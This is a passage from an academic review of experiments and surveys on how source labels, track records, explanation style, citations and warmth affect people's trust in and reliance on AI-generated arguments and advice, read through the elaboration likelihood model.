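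*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* describes two experiments with 1,223 people. A misleading AI-written article affected people's reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to AI or to a human. A warning beforehand reduced people's general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the misinformation did reduce that influence.

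### Conversations that correct false beliefs

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with a language model could durably weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. The facts might have persuaded people, or people might have listened more willingly because a machine seemed impartial. Researchers can test these explanations by using the same model in every conversation and varying whether they describe the partner as a human or an AI.

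Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told 955 people that they were talking to either an AI or an "expert". Everyone was talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 in conspiracy theories and 5 points in other unsupported beliefs, and the description of the partner made no detectable difference. But only 45 percent of the expert group clearly described their partner as human afterwards, and 21 percent suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

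*Artificial Influence?* reports a similar experiment with 1,690 Americans who held a false or unsupported belief. They all talked to the same model, but each believed it was ChatGPT, an expert on the topic, or another survey participant who disagreed with them. The supposed expert reduced their certainty significantly more than the supposed fellow participant did, but ChatGPT did not. This suggests that an expert title can still make good arguments more persuasive and that the name "ChatGPT" doesn't have this effect. However, these comparisons with the fellow participant don't establish that the expert was more persuasive than ChatGPT.

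Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found the clearest disadvantage for the AI label in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. Their analysis included 554 people with negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine. Those who discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a partner described as AI lost about 7 points of confidence in it, compared with about 13 points for those who believed their partner was human. Both groups talked to Claude, a language model from Anthropic, with the same instructions. In a comparison group that talked about the fire department, confidence rose by about 1 point.

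Expertise is an unlikely explanation, because the supposed humans were a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, none of whom had special knowledge of vaccines. Participants rated the human partner as more neutral, and a statistical analysis linked this to the larger change in belief. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, so agreeing with the partner may have led them to rate it as more neutral.

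Ballot and colleagues also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, leaving about 180 in that group. If those 87 had changed their minds only as much as the AI group did, including them would have cut the human advantage from about 6 points to 4. If they had not changed their minds at all, the advantage would have fallen below 2 points. People who saw through the deception may have been harder to persuade anyway, so the advantage is probably smaller than it looks.

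If the source were only a cue, it should have had little influence on people who cared about the topic. Ballot and colleagues suggest that such people use the source as additional information, which the elaboration likelihood model also allows. To find out whether the source acted as a cue or as information, researchers would have to give some people a partner with poor arguments.

### Faulty reasoning under five labels

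Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) varied the quality of the reasoning as well as the label in *Label Over Logic?*. They showed 505 Americans 32 news headlines, each with a reader's comment, and half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. One argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. Each headline appeared with a sound comment for some participants and a fallacious one for others.

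At the start, four groups of participants were each told something different about who wrote the comments: a human, AI, a human with AI assistance, or AI with human assistance. A fifth group was told nothing about the source. In fact, people had written all the comments with help from AI. Participants rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5, and at the end they rated their trust in the commenter on another five-point scale.

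| Label | Fallacious comments | Sound comments | Gap | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.77 | 0.42 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.86 | 0.49 | 3.39 |
| AI | 2.53 | 3.81 | 1.28 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.88 | 1.29 | 3.06 |
| No label | 2.40 | 3.87 | 1.47 | 2.83 |

People rated the sound comments almost the same under every label. They rated the fallacious ones about 3.4 when the label named a human as the main author and between 2.4 and 2.6 otherwise. The gap between sound and fallacious comments was about a third as large under the human label as under the AI label. The interaction between label and fallacy was very large (F = 97.14), and it remained when Nahar and colleagues included only the 415 people who correctly remembered their label.

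If the label had acted only as a cue, it would also have raised the ratings of sound comments, which averaged less than 4 out of 5 and so had room to rise. The pattern looks more like reduced scrutiny, and it is much clearer than in the Missouri experiment, which only hinted that the commission's name reduced scrutiny. Participants also rated the reasoning directly, which avoids a problem with many older materials, where the weak arguments promised less desirable outcomes.

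Participants trusted the human commenter most, and many explained that human comments seemed more genuine. The label "human" doesn't indicate expertise, so the closest parallel is Priester and Petty's finding that some people check a message less when its source is honest. Participants usually took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas with some polish from AI, and "AI with human assistance" to mean a machine's ideas that a person had checked.

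The evaluation times are consistent with this pattern. Participants spent an average of 25 minutes 5 seconds evaluating the comments when a human was the main author and 28 minutes 17 seconds in the other groups, a difference of about 6 seconds per comment. But these totals combine sound and fallacious comments, so it is unclear whether participants spent less time on the fallacious ones in particular.

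The participants may also have noticed the flaws and forgiven them. A reader who thinks a person wrote a careless comment might supply the missing step or hesitate to call the person illogical. That would be biased thinking or politeness rather than reduced scrutiny. Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking participants to name the flaw in each comment and timing them on each one. Participants' confidence doesn't help separate them, because it was nearly the same under every label.

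Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models also rated the fallacious comments lower than the sound ones. The labels had a small overall effect on how logical the models rated the comments, but the ratings did not differ reliably between any two labels once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The labels also did not reliably change the gap between the ratings of sound and fallacious comments.

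### Why did people judge unlabelled comments so strictly?

People rated fallacious comments slightly lower with no label (2.40) than with the AI label (2.53), a difference that chance could explain. If the AI label had made people suspicious, they should have rated the unlabelled comments higher. Compared with no label, the human labels made people less sensitive to bad reasoning, and the AI label left their sensitivity about the same.

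People without a label may have assumed the comments came from AI. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 39 percent of people who saw no label thought a human had written the message, 31 percent thought it was AI, and the rest were unsure. If 39 percent of the unlabelled group in the fallacy study also assumed a human author and gave fallacious comments 3.35, while everyone else gave them 2.53, the average would be about 2.85, well above the actual figure. Nearly everyone would have had to suspect AI to produce that figure, which isn't impossible because the two studies used different samples and texts.

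The instructions are a better explanation. Before starting, participants read that the study was about arguments that lead to errors in reasoning, and they received a short introduction to logical fallacies. They therefore had good reason to look for mistakes unless something reassured them, which the human label may have done but the AI label did not. Readers who haven't been warned about fallacies might examine unlabelled comments much less closely.

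People may also distrust a text whose source is missing. When participants ranked the five kinds of source at the end, 461 of 505 put "no source disclosure" last, and some described undisclosed sources as suspicious. But they ranked it beside four labelled alternatives, which may have made it seem as if someone was hiding something. The group that saw no labels rated the comments without that comparison.

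An earlier finding also suggests that the human label affects ratings more than the AI label does. According to the research survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), Zhang and Gosline found that people rated AI-written marketing and advocacy texts above human-written ones when they did not know the source. Once they knew, they rated the same content more favourably if they thought a human had written it. Zhang and Gosline called this "human favoritism". It fits the higher trust in human commenters, but it does not explain why the label raised ratings only for the fallacious comments.

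### The opposite result with true and false health posts

In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang also varied the quality of the content. In 2024 they showed 433 people in China eight posts in the style of the social network Weibo, four true and four false, on subjects such as food safety and heart health. ChatGPT wrote all of them. Some carried a red notice that AI authorship had been detected, and participants rated how credible each post was.

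The AI label lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.209 on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones, so it reduced the difference between them. In the fallacy study, the difference between good and bad content stayed large under the AI label but shrank under the human label.

This may be because readers can find a fallacy by examining the comment itself, but need outside knowledge to judge whether a way of washing food is safe. Lin and Zhang suggest that some readers assume a machine is objective, which would help false posts, and see AI as cold and poor at explaining, which would hurt true ones. They add that attitudes towards AI are relatively favourable in China.

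A simpler possibility is that the label made people less sure of their own judgement. Lin and Zhang had used a pretest to choose true posts that people found credible and false posts that they mostly did not. Readers who became less certain about both would rate them closer to the middle of the scale, which would produce the same pattern even if they did not believe that AI is objective.

How much readers cared about the topic did not consistently change the label's effect. It made no difference for true posts. For false posts, it mattered on only one of the two topics, where the AI label helped the post more among involved readers. If the label is only a cue, the elaboration likelihood model predicts that it would help less among those readers. But involvement was a questionnaire score, so people who cared more about health may also have differed in other ways.

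Ji and Zhang found that labeling corrections of health misinformation as AI-written made them less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for this, according to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*. If the label hurt weak texts more than strong ones, argument quality affected persuasion more under the AI label, which is closer to the result of the fallacy study than to that of the Chinese study.

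### Authority cues inside the text

A text can also contain authority cues, such as a claim that experts support it. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, tested such cues in short texts about finance, medicine and AI, drafted with help from GPT-4. Half the texts contained phrases such as "experts recommend", "millions of people" or "don't wait". The 52 participants gave 378 sets of ratings. Average trust was 3.90 out of 5 with the cues and 3.97 without them.

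A rough calculation that ignores repeated ratings by the same person puts the effect between −0.24 and 0.10, so a large increase in trust is unlikely. But the analysis combines three kinds of cue, and an appeal to experts could have raised trust while "don't wait" lowered it. Because the analysis also combines the three subjects, the averages don't show how the cues worked in the texts about AI. The phrase "experts recommend" also doesn't identify a particular expert, unlike the reports attributed to a Princeton professor.

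The sample was small and mostly male, young and highly educated. Todkar, a high-school student in California, suggests that these participants may have recognised the phrases as sales techniques. Their reports of what influenced them also need caution, because they rated a disclaimer's effect on their opinion at an average of 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer, and 3.40 when there was one in bold. The study measured trust without comparing strong and weak arguments, so it cannot show whether the cues changed how closely participants scrutinised the message.

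The fallacy study included eight types of fallacy, one of which was the appeal to authority, which treats an expert's word as enough without other evidence. Participants rated comments that appealed to authority as less logical than comments with false dilemmas, which present only two options when there are more. People who are looking for mistakes may therefore notice when an argument relies only on authority.

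### What an AI label is a cue to

There is little evidence that people treat "AI" as a cue to expertise when they judge policy arguments or discuss false beliefs. If they did, an AI label should make a message more persuasive than no label or an ordinary person's name, but the studies of policy messages and debunking conversations found neither effect. Calling the AI an "expert" may not be enough either. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes a study by Teigen and colleagues in which people rated an argument as less persuasive when it was attributed to an "AI expert" than when the same text was attributed to a human expert.

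In some tasks, the AI label is a mild cue to untrustworthiness. It made a British news article seem less accurate and true Chinese health posts less credible, and opponents of the COVID-19 vaccine saw an AI partner as less neutral. In an experiment described in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers led some participants to see a language model as politically biased, and those participants rated it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. The "AI" label alone may have little effect on readers who have no particular reason to suspect bias.

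For policy messages and most debunking conversations, the label seems to be neither kind of cue, or too weak a one to detect. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang that supports this. Across 121 experiments with 53,977 people, AI and human sources had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, although AI had less effect on people's stated intentions. Even with an average difference close to zero, AI sources could be more persuasive than human ones in some tasks and less persuasive in others.

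In two experiments described in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. An argument for paying student athletes can be equally good whoever wrote it, but a photograph supports a claim partly because a camera recorded the event, so learning that AI made the image removes that support.

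The meaning of the label may also be changing. The policy, news and Chinese health experiments used data from 2024. The vaccine and fallacy studies are more recent and found the clearest advantages for human labels. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become more wary of language models, but the studies also used different tasks, so comparing them can't establish a trend. None of these experiments let people learn how often the source was right, as they can when an AI adviser answers several questions.

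## Experiments on following AI advice and explanations

An adviser who answers several questions builds up a record, and Goldman thought that this record was often a novice's best guide. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people use an AI model's record to decide how much to rely on it. Reliance means adopting an adviser's answer in one's own decision. Trust is an attitude, and the two can differ because people sometimes follow advice they doubt.

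### An adviser with a record

Jones and colleagues wrote thirty questions with two possible answers each, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One was whether a billiard ball or an Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. Students in a trial run got 47 percent right, slightly worse than guessing.

In the main experiments, participants first answered all the questions alone and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. The adviser was right on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often the participant switched to its answer. The first three experiments involved 671 psychology students, and the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI has since withdrawn.

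Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. In both, the fifth question was one they had felt unsure about. In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random and used as the fifth question the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser had to talk them out of a right answer. Some students in this experiment saw a one-line hint naming an answer instead of having a conversation. The table shows the percentage who adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

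| Student's own answer, and form of advice | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, conversation | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| Unsure, conversation | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| Sure and correct, conversation | Yes | 67 | – | 21 |
| Sure and correct, conversation | No | 38 | – | 48 |
| Sure and correct, hint | Yes | 25 | – | 6 |
| Sure and correct, hint | No | 19 | – | 16 |

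Students followed an adviser with a good record far more often than one with a bad record when they got feedback, but the record made no detectable difference without it. In the third experiment, they followed the consistently wrong adviser more often (48 percent against 38), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .35).

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. The third experiment doesn't quite fit this conclusion, because a good record seems to have increased trust. After feedback had confirmed that the adviser was right four times, 67 percent of students followed its wrong advice on a question, compared with 38 percent of those who had the same adviser but no feedback.

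Students sometimes noticed that an adviser was poor and followed it anyway. In the first experiment, students who had just watched the adviser fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61 percent took its answer to the fifth question. These students had little confidence in their own answers, and the researchers estimated that about 40 percent of students would have switched by chance.

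The hints show that a record can work as a cue, since they gave no reasons and students with feedback still followed the reliable ones more. A good record raised the share of students who followed the adviser by 46 percentage points in conversation and 19 for hints. Jones and colleagues compared odds instead and found no reliable difference between the two effects, although the raw percentages imply that a good record multiplied the odds of following the adviser by about eight in conversation and about five for hints. Conversation also had an effect of its own, with 42 percent of students switching after a conversation and 17 percent after a hint. Good reasons could account for that, but so could fluency or the amount of text.

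### Does an unreliable adviser prompt deeper thought?

Priester and Petty found that some people examine a message more closely when they doubt the source's honesty. Citing Petty and Cacioppo, Jones and colleagues tested a similar idea in their first experiment, but they used the truth of the adviser's answer instead of pretested argument quality. If a bad record made students think harder, they should have become better at telling a sound case from an unsound one. A poor record should then have widened the margin by which the adviser's success rate for right answers exceeded its success rate for wrong answers.

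The results mostly went against this prediction. The advantage of arguing for the truth was not reliably larger for the half-right adviser than for the always-right one. It was smaller for the always-wrong adviser than for the always-right one, at least as measured by how far students' confidence moved (p = .042).

The researchers had also predicted that the half-right adviser would prompt more thought than the always-wrong one, and the changes in confidence supported this (p = .023). With only two possible answers, students can simply choose the opposite of what an always-wrong adviser recommends, but with a half-right adviser they have reason to consider its arguments. However, these comparisons rest on about twenty students per group. Whether advice is correct is also a poor measure of how strong its argument is, because a language model can argue plausibly for a wrong answer. Only a pretest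 could show whether the arguments for wrong answers drew more objections.

Jones and colleagues got a clearer result by pooling conversations from all four experiments in which the truth of the adviser's answer did not depend on its record. The AI adviser persuaded over 81 percent of people when it argued for a right answer and 71 percent when it argued for a wrong one. This advantage grew with people's initial confidence, from about 1 percentage point for someone who was 50 percent sure to about 17 points for someone who was 90 percent sure, according to the researchers' statistical model. Hints showed no such advantage, which suggests that confident people used something in the conversation to judge the case.

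If confidence is a fair sign of knowledge, this fits the elaboration likelihood model's claim that people need both ability and motivation to weigh arguments. Part of the advantage may come from the adviser's behaviour, since it abandoned its position in 8 percent of the conversations in which it had to defend a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it defended a right one. When the researchers excluded these conversations, the overall advantage fell just short of significance but still depended on confidence.

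People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade. In the first three experiments, the adviser's success rate was 3.9 points lower for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition. After correction for the number of traits tested, this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .054), but the corresponding result for changes in confidence was significant (p = .009). Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no more resistant than others.

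Jones and colleagues suggest that a willingness to think may protect people better than expertise does. That is plausible, but the elaboration likelihood model predicts more specifically that people high in need for cognition will resist poor arguments and accept good ones. The researchers report only a general resistance. Students also filled in the questionnaire after the conversations, so having just accepted bad advice may have changed how some of them described themselves.

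### AI advisers and human advisers

In the fourth experiment, 263 people recruited online discussed the questions with either another participant or GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. All of them received feedback. Across all five questions, including those on which the adviser agreed with them from the start, people's final answers matched the AI's 83 percent of the time and the human adviser's 65 percent of the time.

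The researchers called both kinds of adviser "an advisor", so the study did not test the effect of labels. Most people who talked to GPT-5 guessed correctly that it was an AI. Those who talked to a person guessed no better than chance, and their guess made no detectable difference to whether they followed the advice. The AI also had an advantage on the first question, before either adviser had a track record. Among people who disagreed with their adviser on that question, 83 percent of those advised by the AI switched to its answer, compared with 50 percent of those advised by a person.

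The messages themselves are a likelier explanation. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human ones, and it used mathematics in 59 percent of conversations, compared with 13 percent for humans. Even when arguing for a right answer, human advisers made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for GPT-5. The AI's messages were therefore both better and longer, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of quality and length. The human advisers were also ordinary participants who often had to defend an answer they had not chosen themselves, so the result is little evidence of how an AI would compare with an expert.

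On the fifth question, a perfect record raised GPT-5's success from 55 to 90 percent. Human advisers' success rose only from 45 to 51 percent, a difference that chance could explain. Jones and colleagues suggest that people gave human advisers less credit for being right because they had seen them give poor reasons for right answers. If so, people were paying some attention to the explanations as well as to the record.

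### Long explanations and dense ones

Petty and Cacioppo found that the number of arguments alone could sway uninvolved people. Something similar may happen with AI explanations. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States a model's answers to exam or trivia questions, each with an explanation, and asked how likely the answers were to be right. The researchers had picked questions that the models got right only 50 to 63 percent of the time, and people overestimated this accuracy when they read the ordinary explanations. In a second experiment that varied the length of the explanations, longer ones made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

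Those readers may have been impressed by length itself, or by the additional reasons that a longer explanation can contain. Most participants knew too little about the exam subjects to check those reasons, but might still sensibly have counted them in the answer's favour. To separate the effect of length from the effect of additional reasons, researchers would have to lengthen some explanations with more reasons and others with padding.

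The density of factual claims raises the same problem. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues studied political conversations between AI models and about 77,000 people. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports their findings that AI arguments persuaded more when they were dense with information, and that inaccurate claims could be as persuasive as accurate ones. Accuracy should have mattered if people were checking the claims, but few people can check a statistic in the middle of a conversation. Because each claim that might be true is some evidence for the conclusion, a person could follow every point, give each a little weight and still be misled. An experiment that kept the number of claims constant and varied how well they supported the conclusion would show whether people weigh the claims or only notice how many there are.

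### Stated confidence

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the explanations sounded, and people were more confident in the answers when the wording was more certain. Language models compute a probability for each possible answer, which users normally don't see. The researchers matched the wording to these probabilities, so that an explanation sounded doubtful when the probability was low. People's confidence then came closer to the models' accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

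This result is useful, but people may have done better without scrutinising the explanations more, because the cue they already relied on had become informative. This matters because people who depend on a model's tone have no protection when it sounds sure but is wrong.

### Citations and the underlying evidence

A citation lets readers check an answer, but it may also reassure those who never open it. In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the model listed sources, although they clicked on a source only 22 to 28 percent of the time. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) suggest that the sources' reputation may have helped more than their contents. Kim's team had selected good sources, so the reassurance was justified in that case.

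People who check a chatbot's answers may not use the links it gives them. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people a chatbot that answered half of its questions wrongly and always supplied working links. A browser extension recorded the pages participants opened. The chatbot's links made up about 1 percent of the visits to pages other than AI tools. A button beside the chatbot opened a web search for the same question, which may have been more convenient than using the links.

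Warren and colleagues removed this inconvenience by putting the evidence on the same page as the AI's answer. They showed 208 people eight claims, one of which was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. Everyone could open two documents that the verdict was based on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research, and reported what they based their decision on.

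| Basis for the decision | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| Evidence documents | 68% |
| AI's explanation | 52% |
| AI's verdict | 41% |
| AI's stated certainty | 31% |
| Own knowledge | 20% |

Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened either. Participants used the AI's verdict 73 percent of the time when it was right and 36 percent when it was wrong. This difference is rather like the gap in persuasion between strong and weak arguments, and it suggests that most people were judging the content.

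People used the explanations partly in place of the evidence. In the group without explanations, 83 percent of people opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the two groups with them. People with explanations were no more likely to accept wrong verdicts, perhaps because the explanations pointed to particular passages and some readers spotted mistakes in them. People who trusted the system more tended to use the explanation more and the evidence less, though they reported their trust only at the end.

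Participants also used the verdict more often when the system was more certain (63 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent). The researchers had chosen the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were right as often as they were wrong, so the system's certainty did not indicate its accuracy in this set. However, each claim had its own level of certainty and there were only eight claims, so some of the difference may come from the claims themselves.

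Even the evidence could act as a cue. Some people tried to guess how reliable the documents were from their format and use of statistics. The documents did not name their sources, but one participant still mentioned data from "respectable sources".

The high rate of checking probably depended on the setting. In early trials, people had concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI, so Warren and colleagues changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict, and limited people to five minutes per claim. People were still paid for their time and had eight short tasks, with two documents for each.

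### Warmth and tailoring

*The Decision to Verify* compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one that reworded the neutral answers, opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. Because the factual content was the same, they cannot have been responding to better arguments.

The same researchers got a different result in *Personalized to Persuade*. They told 407 people in Britain about Harborview, an invented city that planned to build flood barriers. A group of experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and then decided again. The assistant had the same counterarguments for everyone, but its tone was either warm or neutral, and for half of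 the participants it explained its points through their own job, studies or hobbies.

The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each reduced the loss of confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The assistant that was both warm and tailored did about as well as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade, or that the added analogies diluted the arguments. After they controlled for answer length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer significant.

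Because the arguments were identical, this is a fairly clean test of cues. It shows that a friendly or personal manner does not reliably persuade people who have no opinion yet. It cannot show whether the manner changed how closely they examined the arguments, because nobody received weaker ones. Earlier claims for tailoring also lacked a needed comparison. Yazan and colleagues point out that Hause Lin and colleagues identified tailoring as the most effective strategy in three experiments, then found no significant effect when they added a group that received untailored answers.

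Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed people's decisions. In every version, more than half of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Yazan and colleagues take this as a sign that people are more likely to defer to an AI than to an expert. The design does not support that comparison, because the assistant spoke last, nobody responded on the experts' behalf, and no group reconsidered the budget without talking to the assistant.

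### Sounding like an expert

In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) tested the effects of an expert's writing style and title separately. They wrote advice on eight financial decisions in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online community, keeping the recommendation and figures the same across styles. They showed the advice with the correct source label, a wrong one or none. The 285 American participants rated each piece of advice.

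Advice in the planner's style seemed clearer and more relevant than advice in the AI style, by about a third of a standard deviation, and less likely to cause harm. The planner's label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable. There was no sign that either effect depended on the other. When people compared all three styles without labels, 48 percent ranked the planner's first.

The planner's style was more than a peripheral cue because it included general principles and explicit trade-offs, which a person deciding whether to pay off a debt can use. The label is closer to a pure cue. It also raised ratings of how clear and relevant the text was, which could mean that a label biases how people judge content. That result was modest (p = .035), and the researchers tested three labels on four kinds of rating, so chance could have produced it.

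### Testing the theory and borrowing its terms

Much of the research on AI persuasion refers to the elaboration likelihood model without testing it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two routes as background. *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making* (2026) proposes using the two routes to analyse AI-assisted decisions, and *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) recommends manipulating the route in future experiments. Yazan and colleagues expected tailoring to work through both routes by building trust, but tailoring did not change trust.

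Accepting an AI's answer does not by itself show that a person took the peripheral route, because they may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. To tell the difference, a study needs to vary both argument quality and people's motivation or ability.

Kapadia and colleagues came closest to varying involvement, because half of their scenarios had higher stakes. Higher stakes made people more concerned about harm but, contrary to the theory's prediction, did not reliably weaken the link between the source's perceived knowledge and people's trust or willingness to follow the advice. However, as in the dialogues that Madsen and Wong used, the stakes belonged to a fictional person, so the participants themselves had nothing to lose.

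The best support for the theory among these studies is therefore the pooled result from Jones and colleagues, in which people who were sure of their answers were better at telling true cases from false ones. That result concerns ability and comes from an exploratory analysis. None of these experiments tested whether a real personal stake makes people rely less on an AI's apparent expertise and more on its arguments.

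### Getting people to check

Designers have tried to increase scrutiny by making people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar measures, which they called cognitive forcing. The measures reduced acceptance of wrong AI advice more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The benefits were also greater for people high in need for cognition, who probably need the least encouragement to think carefully.

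The later experiments show that answering before getting advice can offer only limited protection. Everyone in the studies by Jones and colleagues answered the questions alone first, and the instructions warned that the adviser might be wrong and asked them to think critically. Without feedback, over 40 percent of the confident students still gave up a correct answer after a conversation. The Harborview participants also made a decision before using the assistant. None of these studies included people who didn't answer first, so doing so may have helped somewhat.

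Feedback worked better, but it requires someone to know the right answer soon afterwards. People often ask an AI because they don't know the answer, and the results of medical or financial advice may take years to appear.

In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues on medical questions, short phrases of doubt such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people agree less with an AI's answers. Longer explanations of uncertainty have worked less well. In the fact-checking study, explaining why the system was unsure did not reduce reliance on wrong verdicts compared with explaining the verdict or giving no explanation, and some readers found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory.

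Checking takes time, and some people in *The Decision to Verify* checked every answer because they wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot. Searching can also mislead people. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Kevin Aslett and others in which searching online made people 18 to 22 percent more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true. In Yazan and colleagues' own study, people who consulted another AI tool gave more accurate answers, while those who used ordinary web pages did not. The participants chose their own sources, so the more accurate group may have been better at finding information.

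## Surveys and browsing records of how people check AI answers

The experiments on AI advice paid people to consider a few answers at a time. At work or at home, people decide whether to check an answer, and often nobody tells them afterwards whether it was right. Many people now face that decision. In *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), six in ten American adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, and about half said they use chatbots. According to the elaboration likelihood model, people should examine an answer more closely when it matters to them and when they are able to judge it.

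### Confidence and critical thinking at work

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, such as programmers, designers and administrators, who used AI tools at work at least once a week. The workers described 936 tasks in which they had used AI and said they had thought critically in 555 of them (59 percent). For each task, they also rated three kinds of confidence from 1 to 5.

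The researchers estimated how each rating was related to the odds of critical thinking when the other factors stayed the same. The last column of the table converts these estimates into percentages for a task that would otherwise have a 60 percent chance of involving critical thinking.

| Difference between workers or tasks | Odds multiplied by | New chance |
|---|---|---|
| One point more confidence that AI can do the task | 0.50 | 43% |
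| One point more confidence in doing it without AI | 1.30 | 66% |
| One point more confidence in evaluating AI's output | 1.36 | 67% |
| One standard deviation more inclined to reflect on work | 1.68 | 72% |

The results for confidence in AI and for the habit of reflection are clear (both p < .001). Those for workers' confidence in their own abilities are more tentative (p = .026 and .046). General trust in AI made no detectable difference once the analysis included confidence in AI for the particular task.

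This resembles the prediction of Chaiken's sufficiency principle that people who are already confident in a source have less reason to examine its output. Confidence in evaluating the output is a rough measure of ability. But Lee and colleagues did not ask workers to rate how important each task was, so we can't tell from their statistics whether a personal stake increases scrutiny.

In their written explanations, 116 workers did mention the stakes, saying they thought critically to avoid bad consequences. One double-checked a pharmacist's training record because a mistake could lead to suspension. Others said that a task was too trivial to need critical thinking (55 people) or that they had no time for it (44), like a sales representative with a daily quota to meet. Another 58 said they had difficulty inspecting the AI's output, for example because they didn't know enough about the subject.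 These reasons correspond closely to motivation and ability in the elaboration likelihood model, although people may give the reason that sounds most sensible rather than the true one.

It is also unclear what workers meant by thinking critically. Their examples included setting goals, rewriting prompts and adjusting the tone of an email, none of which involves scrutinizing arguments. Some workers confused spending less effort on a task with thinking less critically about it, especially when they were happy with the result.

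The relationship with confidence could also run in the opposite direction. A worker who checks an answer and finds a mistake will report critical thinking and may then give the AI a low rating. Easy tasks could produce the same correlation, because people trust AI to do them and there is little to check.

### What people do after reading an AI summary

Browsing records don't depend on people's memory of their own thinking. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed what 900 American adults did online in March 2025, using tracking software they had agreed to install. About 18 percent of their 68,879 different Google searches produced an AI summary. The table shows what people did next, as a share of visits to each kind of page. The last row is the remainder.

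| Next action | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched again or went to another site | 65% | 69% |

People clicked a result on only 15 percent of the search pages without a summary. Since they usually left a search page without following a link anyway, the 1 percent figure doesn't necessarily mean that hardly anyone checks.

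The searches that produced summaries also differed from those that didn't. Google produced a summary for 60 percent of searches that began with a question word, but only 8 percent of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website, while someone who asks a question may need only a one-sentence answer.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Pew analysis that adjusted for such differences and for each person's habits. When there was a summary, the odds of clicking a result were still about half as high. The odds of ending the session were about 1.6 times as high with a summary for a simple search, and about 1.2 times as high for a search that began with a question word. Chapekis and colleagues make no claim about cause because the summaries were not randomly assigned.

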